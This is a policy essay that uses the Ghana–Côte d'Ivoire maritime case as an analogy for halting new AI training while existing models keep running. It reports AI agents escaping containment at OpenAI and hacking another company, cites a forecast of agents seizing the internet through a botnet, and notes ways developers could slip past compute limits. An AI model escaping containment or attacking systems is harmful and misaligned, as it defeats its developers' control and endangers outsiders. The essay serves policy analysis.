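Ghana got the boundary it wanted, but the chamber rejected its main argument, that the two countries had tacitly agreed on a line. The chamber had several reasons for this besides the limits of oil practice as evidence.

The Special Chamber had to draw a boundary that would divide the water and the fish as well as the seabed, so even a firm understanding about oil would not have settled who could fish where. Ghana also relied on letters in which Ivorian officials allowed survey ships to turn round near the "maritime boundary", but the judges held that using the phrase did not prove that the countries had agreed on one. Both governments had treated the boundary as unsettled in their exchanges of 1988 and 1992 and in the talks that began in 2008, which suggested that they had not agreed on one.

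Mensah agreed that Ghana had not met the high standard of proof. He thought the line might have been only "an agreed line of convenience for a particular purpose".

Paul Reichler argued for Ghana that even if fifty years of practice did not amount to an agreement, it was a relevant circumstance that justified moving the equidistance line a little. The chamber refused because this would have given effect, under a lower standard of proof, to an agreement it had rejected. That was a sound reason, and the refusal made very little difference to Ghana, since the unadjusted line was nearly the same.

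Ghana's estoppel argument, based on Côte d'Ivoire's decades of silence about the line, failed for a related reason. Estoppel requires a clear and consistent representation by the other state, and the chamber found that Côte d'Ivoire had not made one by words, conduct or silence. The chamber therefore did not need to settle all of Côte d'Ivoire's objections. According to the published record of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, these were that estoppel was a contested idea in international law, that no rule allowed a court to fix a boundary by it, and that Ghana had neither relied in good faith on Côte d'Ivoire's conduct nor suffered from doing so.

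### Drilling before the judgment

Côte d'Ivoire also asked the chamber to hold Ghana responsible for its earlier drilling. The wells turned out to be on Ghana's side, so the judges could have rejected the claim on that ground alone. They went further and held that a state does not violate its neighbour's rights by working in an area that a court later gives to the neighbour, if the work took place before the judgment and both states had claimed the area in good faith.

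The judges reasoned that both states have a legal basis for claiming the seabed where their claims overlap. A judgment creates an exclusive right by giving one claim priority over the other, so neither state held that right before.

This protects governments from being punished for losing an honest dispute. The objection is that a coastal state's rights over its shelf are inherent under UNCLOS and do not depend on occupation or proclamation, so it is odd for them to become enforceable only when a court draws the boundary.

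The ruling also fits poorly with the chamber's earlier order. In 2015 the chamber declined to protect Côte d'Ivoire's oil revenue because money could make up for its loss. But under the rule announced in 2017, Ghana would not have owed damages for oil it produced in good faith before the judgment, even if Côte d'Ivoire had won the whole of TEN. That loss would have gone uncompensated even though it could be calculated.

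The 2017 rule makes interim orders more important in later disputes. A state that expects to win can no longer count on damages for work done before the judgment, so it has more reason to ask a court to stop the work. It also has a stronger argument that its lost revenue is irreparable.

### The duty of restraint

A state can avoid violating its neighbour's rights over the seabed and still break a separate duty about how to behave during the dispute. Until the two states agree on a boundary, Article 83(3) of UNCLOS requires them to make every effort to reach practical provisional arrangements, such as sharing revenue from the disputed area or leaving it alone. They must also make every effort "not to jeopardize or hamper the reaching of the final agreement".

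These are duties of conduct, so a state can satisfy the first by negotiating seriously even if the talks fail. The second does not require it to stop all economic activity, but it is hard to decide when an activity starts to hamper an agreement. A new oil field could do so by making one side less willing to compromise or by destroying the other side's trust.

The chamber rejected Côte d'Ivoire's claim under both parts of the article. Côte d'Ivoire had never proposed a provisional arrangement, so it could not complain that Ghana had refused one. On the second part, the judges said it would have been preferable for Ghana to suspend its oil work when Côte d'Ivoire asked, but they noted that Ghana had complied with the 2015 order. They also relied on the fact that Côte d'Ivoire had complained only about activities in "the Ivorian maritime area", because the judgment placed none of Ghana's drilling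 there.

The last reason is weak as a reading of article 83(3), even if it reads Côte d'Ivoire's submission correctly. The duty exists because nobody yet knows where the boundary lies. If a state could meet the duty by winning the case, the article would give little guidance to a government deciding whether to drill, because whether drilling breached the duty would depend on a judgment years away.

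Judge Jin-Hyun Paik took the duty more seriously, writing in a separate opinion that Ghana should have known from February 2009, when Côte d'Ivoire proposed its own line, that there was a dispute and where the disputed area lay. Ghana nevertheless continued and stepped up its activities. Paik concluded that its conduct was "far from the exercise of restraint" that the article required, and that Ghana had violated the article. He still joined the unanimous vote against the claim, which as worded covered only the Ivorian side of the boundary.

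A government can apply Paik's view before it knows who will win. But, as Ghana's lawyers had warned in 2015, a neighbour could trigger the duty simply by announcing a new claim. Paik's reading is less open to abuse if restraint means not expanding the work, because a late claim then cannot close an existing industry. The 2015 order imposed something close to that, although it still let Tullow finish building TEN.

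Tsikata, writing from Ghana's side, thought the chamber was torn. It had largely confirmed the boundary Ghana had respected for decades, but it was uneasy that Ghana had not held back once Côte d'Ivoire put forward a very different one.

The ICJ faced the same questions four years later in *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean* (2021), between Somalia and Kenya. Kenya claimed that Somalia had long accepted a boundary along a line of latitude. The ICJ rejected this for lack of compelling evidence, much as the chamber had rejected Ghana's claim of a tacit agreement. It then drew an equidistance line, but moved it in Kenya's favour because the shape of the coast would otherwise have cut off too much of Kenya's maritime area.

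Somalia also complained that Kenya had licensed oil blocks and allowed surveys and drilling in the disputed area. The ICJ adopted the chamber's rule about good-faith claims, so Kenya was not liable for violating Somalia's sovereign rights. On the duty of restraint, the ICJ reasoned that licences and surveys do not permanently change the seabed, and the evidence did not establish with enough certainty that Kenya had carried out drilling that would. It also noted that Kenya had suspended its activities in 2016 and offered to discuss provisional arrangements.

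Ghana would have found the ICJ's approach harder to satisfy. Nobody doubted that Tullow had drilled at TEN and permanently changed the seabed, and Ghana stopped new drilling only when the chamber ordered it to. The ICJ did not say that such drilling always breaks article 83(3), but like the arbitrators in Guyana v Suriname, it gave more weight to physical change than the chamber did.

### Whether the freeze was a mistake

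Almost all the rights the ban protected turned out not to belong to Côte d'Ivoire. In that sense the ban was unnecessary, since Ghana could have drilled all its remaining wells at TEN without harming its neighbour's seabed. But interim orders are meant for cases where the court does not yet know who is right, so Ghana's win does not by itself make the order unreasonable.

If Côte d'Ivoire had instead won the whole area, the ban would have spared it more than a dozen new wells. But it would have inherited a field that Ghana had chosen to develop and had already sold millions of barrels from, and it would have received no damages under the 2017 rule. Critics would then have said that the freeze was too narrow. The order was a compromise between freezing too much and freezing too little, so part of it was bound to look wrong whichever side won.

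A better criticism is that the judges could have considered more of what was knowable in 2015. Equidistance was already the usual method, and maps showed that the coasts were fairly straight. Mensah doubted even then that Côte d'Ivoire would win, but the plausibility test treats a claim with a 10% chance of succeeding much like one with a 50% chance.

With the worked example's invented numbers, a ban on new wells was worthwhile only if Côte d'Ivoire's chance of winning was above 23%. If the judges privately thought the chance was 10%, the ban was not worthwhile even before the result was known, unless they valued an untouched seabed much more than the example assumes.

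Judges who announced in April 2015 that one side would probably lose might have found it hard to hear that side fairly in 2017, which was a good reason not to ask for such an estimate. A low threshold protects the fairness of the final hearing, but it also means some respondents will have to stop work because of weak claims.

Because the ban covered only new drilling, the losses were fairly small. TEN started on time, and the order held back much less production than a full halt would have. The order may also have helped diplomatically. Tsikata thought the meetings held under it helped ease the tension caused by Ghana's lawsuit. By February 2018, the Ivorian cabinet had approved a licence for Tullow to explore a block next to TEN, across the new boundary.

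Still, Côte d'Ivoire had given no undertaking in damages, so Ghana and the oil companies had no promise of compensation to rely on after Ghana won.

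## Proposals to stop new AI training and keep existing systems running

AI companies also work in stages, so the chamber's compromise has a counterpart in AI. During a training run, computers adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until it does better on large amounts of data. The company then deploys the trained model by making it available for use, inside or outside the company. From then on the parameters stay fixed, and computers use them to calculate each answer, a process called inference.

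A halt modeled on the 2015 order would forbid new training runs, as the chamber forbade new wells. Companies could keep running the models they had already deployed, as Tullow went on to produce oil from wells it had already drilled.

| Offshore oil | AI |
|---|---|
| Seismic survey | Small experiments that help a company plan a large run |
| New well | New training run |
| Drilled well awaiting completion | Trained model awaiting testing and release |
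| Producing well | Deployed model |
| Pipes and wellheads | Data centres and chips |

This is only an analogy. The chamber was protecting a possible owner of the seabed, who has no obvious equivalent in AI. A company also cannot copy a well or use a producing well to drill, but it can copy a model in minutes and use the same chips to run the model or train it further.

### What the proposals do with existing systems

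In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a government moratorium if the companies refused, but did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The pause didn't happen, according to Rep. Sherman's office (*AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*), and no government moratorium followed.

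The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

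| Limit | FLOP | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Larger runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | No larger run on a model that has finished its initial training |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | No larger run at all |

Anyone could train below the lowest limit without asking permission. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would let developers build more capable models within the same limits.

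Existing models would stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that exceeded the top limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues argue that governments cannot stop people from using many of these models because developers have published their parameters. That reason does not apply to models that exist only on a company's own servers, which the company could switch off. The case for exempting those models rests on Scher and colleagues' other aim, to preserve the benefits of AI that is already in safe use.

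The exemption for existing systems also depends on stopping training early enough. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

That second condition has become more pressing since the 2025 draft. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. By the draft's logic, a treaty signed now might have to restrict some models that the draft would have left alone.

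Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages. They expect the halt to last much longer than the 29 months that the chamber's order lasted, potentially for decades.

### The American bill and lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that at first looks similar. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. A statement from Sanders's office described the target of the pause as "increasingly powerful AI". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

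The bill may nevertheless reach models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points to a clause on "precursor" traits, meaning those that could lead to superintelligence. The clause would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six listed traits, and deployment includes use inside a company. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can do both.

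If the sponsors are right about current models and Reason is right about the clause, a company could not lawfully keep or run its best existing model, and only weaker models would stay in use. The bill would then restrict models based on their capabilities, regardless of their age. The offshore equivalent would be a ban on every well above a certain pressure, including those already pumping.

According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing one would probably require more training, so a strict ban on further training could obstruct a safety measure. The MIRI draft allows for this with exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its technical body considers safe.

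The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

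On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They asked for an order to stop the companies from "developing or deploying new AI models", according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report (Swenson, 2026). As described, the order would let the companies keep running the models they had already released.

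The plaintiffs' documents make the line between new and existing systems less clear. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the target as advanced systems "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks", which could include existing ones. Much of the harm alleged in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) came from existing models. The complaint begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. An order that covered only new models would not prevent the same models from doing this again.

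The day after the nonprofits filed the lawsuit, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

### The European Union's transitional rule

The European Union's AI Act treats old and new models differently, although it halts neither. Under article 111, as adopted in 2024, companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for such models. Companies that released a model after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start.

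The cut-off therefore depends on the release date. If two companies finished training on the same day in June 2025, and one released its model in July and the other in September, only the first would get the extra two years. The advantage is temporary, since the first company's model must eventually meet the same duties.

Article 111 has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act generally applies to older ones only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Somebody therefore has to decide when an altered system counts as new, which resembles the question about side-tracks in the oil case.

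| Proposal or law | New models | Existing models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | No training beyond GPT-4's level for six months | Stay in use | Companies did not pause |
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Stay in use, with a limit on further training | Proposal only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Pause, then federal approval | Stay in use unless they have a precursor trait | Not law |
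| Nonprofits' lawsuit (2026) | No development or deployment | Apparently stay in use | No known ruling |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Comply from release | Extra time to comply | In force |

### Rival positions

President Donald Trump would stop neither training nor deployment. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described its development as a race won by whoever reaches superintelligence first. Swenson reports that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, though he has also said he is open to more guardrails.

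The race argument has some force against a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But that is as much a reason to seek an agreement with China as to keep going, and Trump did not explain in his speech why a joint halt would leave the United States worse off.

Some company leaders would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. These statements commit them to little while no agreement to do so exists, but they could make one easier to negotiate.

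In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. In September, the Alliance for Secure AI also declined to endorse the bill and called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, it joined the lawsuit to stop five companies from developing new models.

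If Reason has read the bill correctly, it would halt both training and use of the most capable models, but its sponsors do not present it that way. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more limited proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down individual systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action.

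The Kill Switch Act applies regardless of a model's age, so it could work alongside a ban on new training. The 2015 order contained no such emergency power, so Côte d'Ivoire would have had to return to the judges if a producing well had started to leak.

Allowing training but restricting release would be the opposite of the chamber's compromise, as if the judges had let Tullow drill its wells but not pump oil. The Sanders–Casar bill would partly do this after its pause ended, since companies would need federal approval before public deployment. They would also have to submit plans before development, so training would be regulated too.

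There is a good argument for checking models at release. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Officials can test a model once it exists, whereas a limit on computation is only a rough guide to danger.

The July incident is evidence against relying only on restrictions on public release. According to the complaint, the agents got out of environments within OpenAI, and the company did not find out until days later. Restricting release does not protect outsiders from a model that its developer fails to contain, or stop a thief from copying one.

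### What counts as a new training run

The chamber did not define new drilling, but Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They count any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so the 10²³ limit applies to it.

This is closer to Côte d'Ivoire's definition of new drilling, which counted any fresh crushing of rock, than to Ghana's, which counted only new wells. Further work on a model counts however old the model is. But small amounts of work are exempt, as if the chamber had allowed the first few metres of any hole.

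Estimating the computation involved shows which cases these limits settle. Engineers commonly estimate the computation for training as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are word fragments. Generating text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose that before the treaty took effect, a company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That took

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

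The model is hypothetical, but its size is realistic. Scher and colleagues estimate gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public parameters, at about 5 × 10²⁴. The table shows how the draft's limits would apply to what the company might do next.

| Work after the cut-off | FLOP | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Train a similar model from scratch | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Finish a similar run that was half done | 3 × 10²⁴ remaining | Banned |
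| Train the old model on 1 trillion more tokens | 6 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Fine-tune it on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| Reinforcement learning on 150 billion tokens of its own attempts | 9 × 10²², or 1.2 × 10²³ with the generation of the attempts | Needs approval, or banned |
| Train a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens that the old model wrote | 6 × 10²³, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ with the writing | Needs approval, or banned |
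| Answer 1 billion questions at 10,000 tokens each | 2 × 10²⁴ | No limit, because nothing is training |
| Release a finished model | None | No limit |

The limits are clear for a new training run, extensive further training and light fine-tuning, but unclear on how to count reinforcement learning or training on another model's output.

Under the chamber's 2017 ruling, a well was exempt once drilling on it had begun. The same rule for AI would let a company start an enormous training run the day before a ban and continue it for months. The draft does not allow this, because the company in the example would still have 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP left to run, far above either strict limit.

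A nearly finished run is harder to classify. With 1% left, the remaining computation would be 6 × 10²², which is below the post-training limit. If a 99%-trained model is already "an AI created before this Agreement", the rest is post-training, and inspectors could approve it. If it is not, the whole run is counted together and exceeds the 10²⁴ limit. A drafter could settle this by stating whether computation before the cut-off counts.

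**Further training and fine-tuning.** The company could train the old model on about 167 billion more tokens, or 1.7% of its original training data, before reaching 10²³ FLOP. That is more than enough to teach a model a company's terminology or a new output format, which is why the one billion tokens in the table fall far below every limit.

The limit applies to "any post-training run", and the draft's articles on definitions and training do not state whether several runs on one model count together. A company could therefore propose ten runs of 9 × 10²² each, for a total of nine times the limit on a single run. Each run would need approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones, but a cumulative limit would be simpler. Ghana's reading of the 2015 order left a similar gap for side-tracks.

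California lawmakers proposed a much higher limit in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly summary. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data. The invented model used 6% of the computation needed for coverage, so the bill's thresholds would not have covered anything in the table.

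In reinforcement learning, a model first generates attempts at tasks, a grader scores them, and training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. In the example, generating the attempts takes 3 × 10²² FLOP and updating the parameters takes another 9 × 10²². The total exceeds the post-training limit, although the updates alone do not.

The draft's definition most naturally covers both generating attempts and training on the results, because generating attempts is part of the process that optimizes the parameters. Stating this explicitly would still be wise, because a developer could generate the attempts on one set of chips, call it ordinary use, and then train on the results somewhere else.

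Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The student in the example is a new model, so its training is limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. That training uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors could approve it. If the teacher's compute also counted, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the treaty would ban the training.

A teacher model that writes text seems to fall outside the definition of training, because it does not change any model's parameters. The student may still gain abilities that its own computation could not have produced. Inspectors could object on other grounds, because runs above 10²² may use only methods on an approved list, and the draft treats generating data as a method the list could cover.

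A company can improve an existing model's results without training it, by letting it work longer on each question. A billion long answers would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the computation at which the treaty bans a training run, but would not change any of the model's parameters. The closest equivalent in offshore drilling is pumping faster from an existing well, which the chamber also did not limit.

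*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether computation thresholds should cover only initial training or also later training and use. Counting the computation used for every answer would make the limit depend largely on a model's popularity, since a weak model with many users could exceed it in a day. A limit on computation per task would be better targeted, but it would require inspectors to examine how people use existing systems, which the draft is meant to avoid.

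### Checking the line

A drilling rig is visible from a passing ship, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

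The limit on cluster size restricts the training of new models more effectively than the further training of existing ones. The paper estimates that 16 H100s would need around a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that speed, a new training run would take about two years to reach its 10²⁴ limit, but further training of an existing model would reach its 10²³ limit in only ten weeks. Someone with a published model and an undeclared cluster could therefore break the post-training limit in less than three months, if the model fitted on the chips.

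The limits would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP could achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ today. The draft's restrictions on research would slow this decline, and its technical body could lower the limits, though the United States or China could veto the change.

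The draft clearly improves on the 2015 order in requiring advance notice. A developer would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before starting and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The chamber did not require Ghana to give any such notice.

### Models that are finished but unreleased

A trained model that a company has not yet released resembles a drilled well awaiting completion. The chamber let Tullow complete such wells, and the MIRI draft would let the company do a modest amount of further training and then release the model. The other rules are stricter. The lawsuit, as Swenson describes it, would block the release of anything new. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval, and the EU's transitional rule treats the model as new because it was not on the market by the cut-off.

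Barring the release of models that have already been trained gives companies a reason to rush those models out before the halt begins, when a few more months of testing might have revealed a fault. Allowing their release rewards a company for finishing as many training runs as it can before the cut-off and releasing the models one by one during the halt.

The comparison with a well also fails in an important way because an uncompleted well produces nothing, while a company can immediately use an unreleased model for its own research, including designing the next model. A rule that covered only public release would therefore not apply to a system already in operation.

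## Whether the chamber's reasons apply to AI

The chamber weighed permanent change to the seabed, which money could not repair, against the cost and danger of stopping existing work. It also had no reason to fear that a producing well would become something else before the judgment. Some of these reasons are stronger for AI than for oil, and others are much weaker.

### Harm that nobody can undo

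Taken alone, a training run is easier to reverse than drilling, because a company can delete a trained model but cannot undo a well. An AI company might therefore seem to have a better defence than Ghana had.

That defence fails once the model, or what its developers learned by making it, reaches outsiders. Nobody can recall published parameters, because anyone may have kept a copy, and thieves can copy unpublished ones. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, American companies are far from having security that could withstand a foreign government.

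Methods spread too. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American algorithms and on the output of American models. If the group is right, American training runs also help Chinese developers advance, and deleting the American models later would not undo that progress.

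The best argument against applying the chamber's reasons for freezing new drilling to AI training is that a new well was certain to alter the rock, with only the rock's ownership in doubt, whereas nobody can be sure that a particular training run will do lasting harm. The case against training therefore looks more like Côte d'Ivoire's claim about pollution, which failed for lack of evidence and led only to duties to monitor and cooperate.

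The evidence about AI is better than Côte d'Ivoire's in one respect, because the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July 2026 attacked another company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within a year, perhaps in as little as six months, a similar but more capable group of agents might seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But that forecast is one executive's judgement. A court applying the 2015 test would probably accept that there was a risk but struggle to find that any single run made it imminent. A legislature does not have to apply that test, and it may reasonably act on a smaller probability when the possible harm is much greater than the harm from drilling into the seabed.

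### Money as a remedy

The chamber held that compensation could make up for lost oil revenue. It can also make up for many of the harms AI causes. If a company's system leaks a customer's records or ruins a piece of work, the company can compensate the customer, so protecting the customer doesn't require a ban on training.

Compensation might be impossible after a catastrophe, since the victims might be dead and the company bankrupt. Amodei thought the botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, cites a Financial Times figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue in July 2026. A $300 billion claim would take more than four and a half years of that revenue, even if the company spent nothing on chips or salaries. The AI Futures Project concludes that assessing a risk after the event is useless when one failure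 would be irreversible. The chamber reasoned the same way about the seabed, where far less was at stake.

Delay can also do harm that money cannot repair. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If a halt put off those cures, nobody could compensate the patients who died in the meantime. Ghana could not make this argument, because its oil would still have been in the ground after a delay.

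This is a serious objection to a long freeze on training. It is weaker when existing models stay in use, because medical researchers could keep working with them. The loss would then be whatever newer models would have added.

### The burden of stopping

Far more people use deployed AI than ever depended on TEN. ChatGPT alone reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch in November 2022 (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year.

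Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million software changes on the code-sharing site GitHub that list Claude as a co-author, from 185,517 people over 13 months. That total covers only one company's tool and only public events.

Like the $4.5 billion that Ghana cited, these figures measure the size of an activity, not the cost of stopping it. But if 300 million users each lost the equivalent of just $5 a month, the total would be $18 billion a year, a considerable loss by any standard the chamber might have used.

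Most of the burden of halting existing AI services would fall on people who had no say in whether anyone built the models. Ghana kept building at the TEN field after Côte d'Ivoire protested, which exposed it to the charge of creating a fait accompli. A clinic or shop that bought an AI service did nothing comparable, so the argument from burden is stronger for users of AI than it was for Ghana.

It does not protect every existing model equally. The Financial Times article that Willison quoted was headlined "Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". If most customers are content with cheaper models, a government could withdraw the most capable ones and burden far fewer people.

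A freeze on training alone would do users little harm at first. In the simplest version the AI Futures Project proposes, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money and might have more capacity to sell. They would lose growth, as Tullow did when it could not drill its later wells. A company without a competitive model would lose most, like the holder of an undrilled block.

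### Whether stopping would be dangerous

The chamber accepted that suspending work on existing wells could damage the sea. The corresponding claim about AI is that withdrawing systems people rely on would cause harm beyond inconvenience and expense. Little evidence supports this claim, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

Outages are common but short. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the evening of 3 September 2026, and that users filed over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) records 78 minutes of errors from Anthropic's models that day. Complaints show that people noticed an outage but don't establish that it harmed anyone. An interruption of an hour or so is also weak evidence of what would happen if a model were withdrawn for years.

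Italy provided a longer test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in Austria, France and Spain, over the four working days before and after the block began.

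Less experienced programmers in Italy did better without ChatGPT, probably because it made mistakes they were slow to spot. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, with a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs.

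That finding is old by the standards of AI. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, so removing them would probably hurt more. Italian programmers could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, or get around the block with software that disguised their location.

In the more recent experiment, Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. Participants put off tasks, gave some up and accepted lower standards in their writing. One worked overtime, and another would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own. But six of the ten were students, and a study of this size cannot show what would happen in a hospital or a bank.

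Computer security is the most plausible source of real danger. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. If governments took such models away from defenders, attackers could still use models with published parameters. The short-term effect might still be modest, because Anthropic says defenders already find flaws faster than they can patch them.

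So the argument is about as well supported as Ghana's claim that its wells might flood. A cautious government could give it some weight when choosing between a wide halt and a narrow one. The government could also reduce the danger by withdrawing models in stages and exempting critical services, just as an order to stop work on a well could have allowed maintenance.

### What existing models go on to do

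TEN's wells did the same job every day after production began in August 2016. A deployed model's parameters also stay fixed, but people keep finding new uses for it. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if models never improve again, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. The company is describing its own product, but the general point is sound, because new uses do not require a new training run.

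Existing models also earn money that can pay for the next ones, but that alone does not distinguish them from oil wells, since Tullow could have spent its revenue from TEN on more drilling. The more important difference is that existing models, unlike wells, can help to design new ones.

Models now do a substantial part of the research that leads to their successors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also doesn't measure speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster,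 but not yet twice as fast.

During a freeze, a company could use its existing models to write code, plan experiments and prepare data for when training resumed. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Gains on a large training run would probably be smaller, because engineers have already spent months tuning the code, but they would still let a company train more on the same chips once the freeze ended.

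The analogy is weakest here. The chamber could let old wells produce without helping Tullow drill new ones, but an AI company that keeps its best models running can go on preparing the work a freeze is meant to stop.

The best reply is that a government need not leave existing models unsupervised. The chamber attached monitoring and limits on the use of information to its drilling ban, and governments could attach similar conditions to a training freeze. The AI Futures Project suggests several:

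- Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- They would agree not to train on customers' data or on data that outside companies had generated with AI.
- Independent auditors with wide access inside each company would check what its chips were doing.

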